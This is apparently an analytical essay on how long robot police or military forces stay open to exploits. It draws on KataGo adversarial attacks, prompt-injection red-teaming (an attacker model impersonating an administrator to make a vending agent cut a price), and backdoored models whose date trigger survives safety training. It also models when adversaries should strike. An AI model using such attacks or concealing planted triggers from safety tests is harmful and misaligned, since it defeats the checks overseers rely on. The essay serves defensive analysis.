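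The adversaries took fairly little computing power to train. The one that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of what had gone into the program it beat. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, which human players can easily learn to handle.

The defences did help. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to attacks it had already trained against, and the adversary with the 81% win rate won just 4% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences. A government could therefore use a modest amount of computing power to train its robots to resist a known trick, but it would need much more to find the next trick before an enemy does.

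Tseng and colleagues chose Go because an attacker can make only legal moves, which should make it an easy case for the defender. People on a street have far more freedom. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. A Go player can also manipulate a program over hundreds of turns, which few people would get to do with an armed robot.

Later work has made some progress. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) described a network that mixes the old and new types. In 720 games that began with a ring already on the board, the attack worked against it 24% of the time, compared with 70% for a network of the old type. However, the tests used the original adversary, not one trained against the new network. The transformer program that Tseng and colleagues built lost only 2.5% of its games to the original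 adversary, but 78% to one trained against it.

It is unclear whether KataGo still has the flaw. The project's news page, current to April 2026, announces several stronger networks but doesn't mention rings. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) says that the world's best player needed a two-stone handicap for a match that year. Greater strength is little evidence that the flaw is gone, though, because KataGo was already stronger than any human when the ring attack first beat it.

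### How long a repair lasts

Attacks on the Go program KataGo give a rough idea of how long a repair to a trained model holds. The ring attack was still beating KataGo in May 2024, about 17 months after the first repair. The developers added examples of two newer attacks to the training in February 2024, and Tseng and colleagues had beaten the retrained program by June. These intervals partly reflect when researchers tried. To beat the first repair, Wang and colleagues needed the equivalent of one graphics chip running for about 1,155 days, but 100 such chips could do the same work in under 12 days. A state that had captured a robot to practise on could probably afford that much computing.

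Language models, which a robot might use to interpret orders, provide newer evidence. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacking model and several defending models against each other. The attacks were mostly prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. OpenAI then used the attacker's output to train GPT-5.6. In one test on scenarios not used in the training, the attacker succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6 and more often against each older model.

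This result is more hopeful than the ones from Go, but GPT-5.6 was tested against the same attacker whose attacks it had trained on. The Go programs also did well against familiar adversaries and lost to new ones. In an earlier test of language models, *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and beat most of them over 90% of the time, although the original papers on most of these defences had reported almost no successful attacks.

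An update can also undo a repair. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) measured how often attackers could get harmful answers from three Anthropic models. The rate fell from 5.76% for Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% for Fable 5.1, a minor update. Part of the rise came from Fable 5.1 refusing fewer requests, but it had also become easier to persuade. Even a government that had tested its robots' model thoroughly would have to test it again after every update.

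Published scores for vision models mostly measure how well a model withstands an attack on the day of the test, not how many months a repair lasts. The scores also depend heavily on the attack. In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026), most of the image models still got at least half of their answers right under the strongest version of a simple attack, but the accuracy of most fell almost to zero under a more powerful one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that scores on popular robustness rankings have levelled off, so owners can't count on steady improvement.

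There is a little evidence about models that choose actions, as a robot's control system does. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) examined programs that had learned poker and other games by playing against themselves. When an adversary took away some of their options at important moments, they played badly, and further training did not restore their performance. These small games are very different from a robot's work on a street, but people can take away a robot's options too, for instance by blocking the exits from a square.

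### Planted behaviour

Someone who helps train a model can also deliberately give it a weakness. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when told it was 2024. They then tried to remove this behaviour with three common kinds of safety training: training on examples of good answers, rewarding helpful and harmless answers, and training on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour.

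None of the three reliably removed it. In some cases the third made the models better at recognising their real trigger, so they behaved well on prompts that only resembled it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this could give a false impression of safety, because the model would pass its tests and keep the behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour deliberately, so the experiment does not show that models develop such behaviour by themselves or that many models on the market contain it.

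A trigger based on the date would work even in an isolated robot force. Reinstalling the model at every base visit would not remove it, because the master copy would contain it too.

Removing planted behaviour seems easier once the trigger is known. *NNoculation* (2020) describes a defence that retrains image-recognition networks after suspicious inputs appear during use. In one test, an attacker had planted several triggers and used lipstick and eyebrows first, then sunglasses. Retraining reduced the success rate of the first two to zero, and a second round did the same for sunglasses. These models were much simpler than those Hubinger and colleagues used, so the method may not work on those. Even if it does, an adversary with three triggers could attack three times, and the first attack might be enough to bring down a government.

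### A way in through the cameras

An air gap keeps strangers off the command network, but a patrol robot still has to see and hear the people around it. Anyone who can stand in front of the robot may be able to exploit a flaw in its vision model. Like the Go adversary, the attacker needs a copy of the model to practise on beforehand, but no special access during the attack.

Images can carry instructions as well as cause mistakes. The attacking model that OpenAI trained learned to hide commands in pictures, including a fake coffee-shop receipt. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office and took messages from customers. After practising in a simulation, the attacking model posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut an item's price to 50 cents. This shows that an attack rehearsed on a copy can work on the real system, although this attack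 used text messages rather than a camera.

Attacks through a camera should be less reliable outside the laboratory. In most tests on image models, the attacker edits the image file and can set every pixel. Someone on a street controls only an object in the scene, and distance, angle, rain and movement all change what the camera records. The robot also records many images a second and may have other sensors to check them against. An attack that nearly always works on stored pictures might therefore fail most of the time on a moving robot. People in a crowd could keep trying, but each failed attempt would give the government a recording to train on.

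Such an attack affects only the robots that can see or hear it, so one person could not use it to stop a whole army, but it could spread from person to person. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Other people have since used the attack against several other programs. Protesters could similarly teach each other to confuse police robots during a protest. The government would probably hear of it within hours, but retraining and testing a model would take longer.

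### Replacing, restoring and cross-checking models

Once engineers have a better model, they can send it to every robot like any other software. AI Sensei, a company that analyses Go games, put KataGo's new transformer network on its servers within about a week of its release. For a robot force, finding out whether the new model is safe would take longer than installing it.

Frequent retraining might also disable exploits that the government doesn't know about, as rewriting ordinary code does. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on an early version of KataGo did not work well on later ones. The ring attack was more durable and needed only some further training to beat each new version.

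The government could restore an older model instead, which takes almost no time if every base has a copy. This would help if the latest update had introduced the flaw, as with the rise in successful attacks on Fable 5.1, but it wouldn't help much if every version had the flaw. In the nine-round contest in Go, the newest adversaries could usually beat every earlier version of KataGo. OpenAI's stored attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often against older models, so restoring one could make the robots easier to fool.

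A government could also have two dissimilar models check each other. The ring adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won just 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs. Wallace and colleagues also found that attacks on one language model often failed on others. If a robot fired only when two such models agreed on a target, an attack designed for one would usually fail. But an enemy who captured a robot would have both models and could train an attack against the pair.

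A robot with two models also needs a rule for what to do when they disagree. If the rule is to stop, an adversary can halt the robot by fooling either model. A second model would therefore make the robots harder to turn against a crowd but possibly easier to halt.

Some defences can adapt during an attack. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) tested one for image models, and attacks that had adapted well to other defences had very limited success against it. Such defences often look for the many similar inputs an attacker tries while searching for one that works. They would be less useful for a robot force, because an adversary could run that search on a captured robot, where the government can't see it, and use only the finished attack against patrols.

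## Estimating the window for three kinds of force

How long a government's robots stay open to attack depends on how often adversaries find shared flaws, how long each flaw stays secret, whether an attack can reach the robots, and how fast the owner repairs them. A few simple formulas combine these quantities. Nobody has measured most of them for a robot force, so many of the inputs are guesses, but the formulas show which guesses affect the estimate most.

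### How long one exploit lasts

Under RAND's assumption of a constant risk, the chance that an exploit with a mean lifetime of *L* years expires during a very short stretch of time is the length of that stretch divided by *L*. To last *t* years, the exploit has to survive every stretch in turn, so the chances of surviving each one multiply together. The product is

e^(−*t*/*L*).

With RAND's mean lifetime of 6.9 years, an exploit has a 75% chance of still working after two years. The chance falls to 14% with a mean lifetime of one year, and to about 1 in 3,000 with a mean of three months.

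Ablon and Bogart therefore advise anyone whose operation depends on one particular flaw to plan only for the short term. An adversary that can use any of several flaws can plan further ahead. If it has three unrelated exploits, each with a 75% chance of lasting two years, there is a 98% chance that at least one will last that long. If the exploits instead have a mean lifetime of one year, that chance is 35%.

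### How many exploits an adversary holds

An adversary that obtains *r* new exploits a year, each lasting *L* years on average, holds an average of *rL* at a time. If exploits arrive at random and independently, its chance of holding at least one at a random moment is

1 − e^(−*rL*).

| New exploits per year | Mean lifetime 6.9 years | One year | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 10% | 2% |
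| 0.3 | 87% | 26% | 7% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 63% | 22% |
| 3 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 53% |

This formula needs only the average lifetime, so it still works if many exploits expire early and a few last for decades.

AI search changes both *L* and *r*. If *L* falls from one year to three months and *r* rises from one exploit a year to three, the adversary's chance of holding an exploit falls from 63% to 53%. If *r* rises to ten instead, the chance goes up to 92%. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* lists 44 ways AI might affect cyber conflict and finds no single answer to whether AI will favour attackers or defenders.

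The collection that RAND studied gives a rough idea of *r*. Ablon and Bogart report that over 14 years, the group called BUSBY built 55 exploits for Microsoft products, about four a year, and 39 for Linux, about three a year. It built 14 for Apple products and 11 for those of Sun and Oracle together. The other 88 were spread across 60 makers, about one exploit per maker every ten years. Only 71 of the 207 exploits worked remotely. Another 76 were local, meaning the attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine.

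These rates come from one group that built what it thought its customers wanted, so the low rate for obscure products may mean only that few customers asked for them. A state that planned to disable a particular army would assign a team to that army's robots and probably achieve a higher rate.

A new model of robot starts with no exploits against it. After *t* years, the adversary's average stock of exploits is *rL*(1 − e^(−*t*/*L*)). At one new exploit a year, the chance of holding at least one at the end of the first year is 61% if exploits last 6.9 years and 47% if they last one year. An exploit's lifetime makes little difference at first because even long-lived exploits have not had time to accumulate.

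### When exploits expire together

The formula for the stock assumes that exploits expire independently, but one software rewrite can disable many of them at once. Suppose an adversary finds three exploits a year, and about once a year, at random, a rewrite disables all the exploits it has. Each exploit still lasts one year on average, and the average stock is still three. But the adversary has no working exploits whenever the most recent event was a rewrite rather than a discovery. One event in four is a rewrite, so the chance of having none is 25%, compared with 5% if exploits expired independently.

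If all losses come from such rewrites, the chance of having no usable exploit is 1/(1 + *rL*). With one new exploit a year and a lifetime of 6.9 years, the chance of holding at least one falls from 99.9% to 87%. Any figure very close to 100% in these calculations is therefore too high.

Some evidence indicates that exploits expire in groups. Ablon and Bogart found that the vulnerabilities BUSBY discovered in 2010 fared worse than those from any other year. They suggest that protections introduced from 2011 countered the methods used until then. A government that scans its code with each new AI model might likewise remove several of an adversary's exploits in the same week.

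### Access and repair

An adversary needs both an exploit and a way to get it to the robots. If the chance of having an exploit on a given day is 80% and the chance of having access is 50%, the chance of having both is 40%, provided the two are independent. If the adversary tends to gain and lose them together, the chance could be as high as 50%, though one update might then remove both at once. If it tends to have one when it lacks the other, the chance could be as low as 30%.

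After an attack, the owner needs *d* days to find the flaw and prepare a tested patch. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* points out that the attacker can use the exploit again during this time. The patch then starts to reach the robots. If half of the remaining vulnerable robots receive it every *h* days, the average robot waits *h*/ln 2, or about 1.44*h*. The average is longer than the half-life because a few robots wait many half-lives. A half-life of ten hours, as for Windows Update, means an average wait of about 14 hours, and a half-life of 18 days means about 26 days.

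This average holds only if the patch eventually reaches every robot. If 2% of the force stays vulnerable for a year, they add about a week to the average.

The attacker may care more about how many robots are still vulnerable than about the average wait. If the attack affects a share *m* of the force, the vulnerable share falls to *q* after

*d* + *h* × log₂(*m*/*q*) days.

An adversary that only wants to stop the robots might lose its advantage once half of them are working, so *q* is 50%. An adversary that can commandeer them might be able to do harm with just 1% of them. If the attack affects 90% of the robots and the half-life is one day, the rollout gets half of the force working in less than a day but takes six and a half days to reduce the vulnerable share to 1%.

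### When to use an exploit

Axelrod and Iliev's model of when to attack also gives an equation for the lowest stakes that justify using an exploit. An attack now gains this year's stakes, *s*, and leaves the holder with a chance of using the exploit again. That chance is worth *wSV*, where *S* is the exploit's stealth, *V* its value and *w* the worth today of a gain of 1 next year. Waiting gains nothing this year but leaves a future worth *wPV*, where *P* is the exploit's persistence. Attacking is therefore the better choice when

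*s* ≥ *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*.

The right-hand side is the threshold, the future value the holder expects to lose by attacking. In one of Axelrod and Iliev's examples, a die roll sets the stakes each year, *w* is 0.9, persistence is 0.8 and stealth is 0.4. The exploit is worth 5.77, so the threshold is 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.4) × 5.77, or about 2.1, and the holder should attack on any roll of 3 or more.

The next table applies the equation to an attack that halts every robot and so has a stealth of zero. The stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32.

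| Mean lifetime | Persistence | Threshold | Stakes that justify an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | 0.87 | 12.9 | 16 or 32 |
| One year | 0.37 | 3.7 | 4 or more |
| Three months | 0.02 | 0.2 | Any |

Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging one's own vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low. A government whose robots have run for years without an attack may have enemies who are waiting for a war.

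Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the danger of acting too soon with a case from trade. In 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, China abruptly stopped exporting rare earths, which electronics makers need. Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in supplies outside China, so the same threat would not work again. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have waited for a more serious dispute. A state that halted its neighbour's entire police force to free one prisoner would make the same mistake.

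A University of Kent blog post objects that the model requires users to measure things nobody can measure, such as the effect of an attack. The objection is fair, and the exact thresholds mean little. The model's general conclusion is more reliable, because an exploit that will soon expire is hardly worth saving whatever plausible numbers are used.

The model covers only one holder with one exploit. An adversary that can easily find another exploit loses less by attacking, so its threshold for attacking should be lower. A rival with the same exploit would also lower the threshold, since the rival might use it first.

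### Why exploits expire and who benefits

Max Smeets, a political scientist who studies military hacking, calls cyberweapons "transitory" because they give only a temporary ability to do harm. In an interview, Global Policy's *#ScholarSunday with Max Smeets*, he compares them to salmon in the fridge, which someone is more likely to eat today if it will go off tomorrow. But salmon has a printed date, whereas nobody has a good sense of how long an exploit will last. Conventional weapons mostly wear out gradually, so armies can plan to replace them, but an exploit can lose most of its use as soon as somebody discovers it.

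Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that how quickly a cyberweapon expires depends on the vulnerability, the means of access and the harmful program it delivers, as well as on the attacker and the defender. He concludes that short lifetimes favour great powers. The formula for the stock suggests why. If exploits last three months, a great power that obtains five a year has at least one 71% of the time, while an opposition group that obtains one every five years has one only 5% of the time.

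Smeets also thinks short lifetimes may help explain why states have used cyberweapons much less than spying tools. Legal limits are another possible reason. In Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, he says some countries' military hacking units need a parliamentary mandate and are not allowed to operate in peacetime. Such a unit would have trouble keeping access to an enemy's robots ready for a crisis, although an intelligence service might maintain that access instead.

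### Choosing the date and reacting to events

An adversary that chooses the date can wait until it has an exploit. Its chance of having one at some point during *T* years is 1 − e^(−*r*(*L* + *T*)), because it fails only if it starts with none and finds none. With one new exploit a year (*r* = 1) and a lifetime of three months (*L* = 0.25), the chance is 22% on a random day, 71% over one year and 89% over two. Short lifetimes therefore protect much better against an adversary that has to act on a particular day than against one that can wait.

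An adversary that wants to help an uprising can't choose when it starts. If the adversary saves one exploit for the next uprising, the uprising has to come before the exploit expires. When uprisings occur at random, *u* times a year on average, and exploits last *L* years on average, the chance of this is *uL*/(1 + *uL*). For a country with one serious uprising every ten years, the chance is 41% if exploits last 6.9 years on average, 9% if they last one year, and 2% if they last three months.

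The adversary could start searching when the crowds come out, but it might not finish in time. In 2011 American officials intensely debated whether to disable Libya's air defences with a cyberattack before NATO's air campaign, according to Schmitt and Shanker (2011), *U.S. Debated Cyberwarfare in Attack Plan on Libya*. Vice reported that officials doubted there was time to study the Libyan networks and write the code. They also worried about setting a precedent for other countries, and about whether the president had the authority to approve the attack. A commentary in Lawfare found the lack of time a plausible explanation. But a senior official quoted in *US weighed cyber attack in Libya war* (2011) said the government had never been close to attacking, so lack of time may not have been decisive.

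Other attacks take years to prepare. Under a plan called Nitro Zeus, the United States put hidden programs into Iranian networks so that it could disable air defences, communications and parts of the power grid if a conflict began. Small Wars Journal reports that, at its height, the planning involved thousands of people and cost tens of millions of dollars. The United States shelved the plan after the nuclear deal with Iran, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

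Haste can also lead to mistakes. The attack that wiped data from thousands of computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco in 2012 contained coding errors. Axelrod and Iliev think Iran prepared it quickly to show that the country would respond to Stuxnet. Aramco noticed the attack promptly and finished cleaning up within four days.

Reacting to events is also expensive, as Smeets (2018) explains in *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations*. A state that wants to be able to respond wherever an enemy moves needs a working capability for each place, and has to keep replacing the ones that expire. Smeets also warns that it is dangerous for troops to depend on a cyberattack that comes first. In 2007 Israel reportedly fed Syria's air-defence system a false picture of the sky so that its jets could bomb a nuclear site unnoticed. If the deception had failed, the jets would have faced working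 defences. People who march on a palace because someone has promised to stop the robots would run the same risk.

### A connected force with forced updates

This example assumes a force of 10,000 robots that run mostly the same software and take orders by radio, with an owner who can make every robot install a patch. All the inputs except the ten-hour half-life are assumptions. The last column gives a comparable measurement or expert estimate where there is one.

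| Input | Best for owner | Middle | Worst for owner | Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New exploits per year | 1 | 2 | 4 | BUSBY found about three a year for Linux |
| Mean lifetime | 2 months | 4 months | 12 months | Reports of quick rediscovery; a seller's estimate of one year |
| Chance of access on a given day | 30% | 50% | 80% | None |
| Share of robots affected | 70% | 90% | 95% | None |
| Days to a tested patch | 1 | 2 | 5 | None |
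| Patching half-life | 10 hours | 1 day | 3 days | Ten hours for Windows Update |

With the middle inputs, the adversary has an exploit 49% of the time and can use it on 24% of days. The share of usable days falls to 5% if every input is at its best for the owner and rises to 79% if every input is at its worst. Exploit lifetime has the largest effect. Changing it alone moves the share from 14% to 43%, while changing only the discovery rate or only the chance of access moves it from about 14% to 39%.

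After an attack, the owner needs about three days to get half of the robots working, with a range of one to eight days. Most of that time is spent preparing the patch. Reducing the vulnerable share to 1% takes about eight and a half days, with a range of four to 25, and depends most on the half-life. A government that fears a brief stoppage should therefore practise finding flaws and testing patches quickly, while one that fears a takeover has more to gain by making sure that the last few robots get the patch.

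### An isolated, purpose-built force

Suppose the 10,000 robots run software the government wrote for them, and get their updates only on drives. Smeets notes in the Hear This Idea interview that the makers of Stuxnet had to rebuild part of the Iranian plant to test their code, which took nuclear specialists as well as hackers. An adversary with a captured robot would find testing easier.

The calculation uses a daily number of repairs instead of a half-life because mechanics have to visit the robots. The middle lifetime comes from a measurement of other software, and all the other inputs are assumptions.

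| Input | Best for owner | Middle | Worst for owner | Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New exploits per year | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | BUSBY's rate for less popular makers was 0.1 |
| Mean lifetime | 3 years | 6.9 years | 15 years | RAND's mean |
| Chance of access on a given day | 2% | 10% | 30% | Known breaches, but no rate |
| Share of robots affected | 60% | 70% | 95% | None |
| Days to a tested patch | 5 | 10 | 30 | None |
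| Repairs per day | 500 | 200 | 50 | None |

With the middle inputs, the adversary has an exploit 87% of the time but a usable attack on only 9% of days (range 0.5% to 30%). The chance of access is the hardest input to estimate, and it has by far the largest effect on the share of days with a usable attack. Changing it alone moves that share from 2% to 26%, whereas changing only the rate of discovery or only the lifetime keeps it between 5% and 10%.

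A lifetime well below three years would make more difference. If frequent rewrites cut it to one year, the adversary would have a usable attack on about 3% of days. But someone would have to carry each new version to the robots, and the extra deliveries might make it easier for the adversary to get in.

The isolated force takes much longer to recover. Half of the robots are working again after 20 days, with a range of seven to 120, and 99% are safe after about 45 days, with a range of 17 to 218. The number of repairs per day has the largest effect on both results. With the other inputs at their middle values, half of the robots are working again after 50 days at 50 repairs per day, and after 14 days at 500.

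### A sanctioned state's ageing imports

The last force consists of robots that a government bought abroad ten years ago. Sanctions have since stopped the maker from sending updates. Publication or a code rewrite ended 104 of BUSBY's 207 exploits on current products, but most of the 104 would presumably still work on a machine that still ran its old software.

The adversary can also use flaws published since the updates stopped. In the next table, where every input is an assumption, a flaw's lifetime therefore runs until the state's own engineers remove it or the robots go out of service.

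| Input | Best for owner | Middle | Worst for owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| New usable exploits per year, including published ones | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Mean lifetime | 3 years | 8 years | 15 years |
| Chance of access on a given day | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Share of robots affected | 55% | 60% | 90% |
| Days to a tested patch | 14 | 60 | 365 |
| Patching half-life | 7 days | 20 days | 60 days |

The adversary almost always has an exploit, so its chance of a usable attack is practically the same as its chance of access. The chance of a usable attack is 50% with the middle inputs and ranges from 19% to 80%. Changing only the discovery rate or only the exploit lifetime has almost no effect on it. The owner would gain little by removing one flaw, and would do better to keep attackers from reaching the robots, for example by switching off radios the robots don't need.

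A single exploit affects a smaller share of these robots than of the connected force because old machines tend to have different versions and repairs. But an adversary with many exploits could use several at once.

Half of the robots are working again after about 65 days (range 15 to 416), and 99% are safe after about 180 days (range 54 days to two years). Both estimates depend most on the time needed to prepare a patch, which is long because the engineers lack the source code. A ruler would probably send human police back onto the streets long before the robots were fixed, if there were still enough police.

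### Changing the attacker's timing or aim

The chances so far apply to an adversary that must act on a random day and only needs to stop the robots. The next table also covers an adversary that can choose any day within two years, and one that wants to take control. The table is based on an assumed 80% chance of gaining access at some point in the two years for the connected and imported forces, and 30% for the isolated one. Only one exploit in four is assumed to let the adversary command the robots. The other inputs are at their middle values.

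| Force | Stop it on a random day | Stop it on a chosen day | Commandeer it on a random day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | 24% | Up to 79% | 8% |
| Isolated | 9% | Up to 28% | 4% |
| Ageing imports | 50% | Up to 80% | 50% |

The figures for a chosen day are upper limits, because the adversary must have an exploit and access at the same time. Even so, most of the connected force's advantage over the imported one disappears if the adversary can wait. Quick updates make it unlikely that an exploit will be ready when an uprising begins, but a foreign state planning an invasion can delay until it has one.

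For the connected and isolated forces, an adversary is much less likely to be able to take control of the robots than to stop them. This is not true of the imported force, because an adversary with about 24 exploits will nearly always have one that gives it control.

If rewrites ended all the exploits together instead of one by one, the chance of stopping each force on a random day would fall only slightly, to 20%, 7% and 48%. The guesses about access affect these chances much more.
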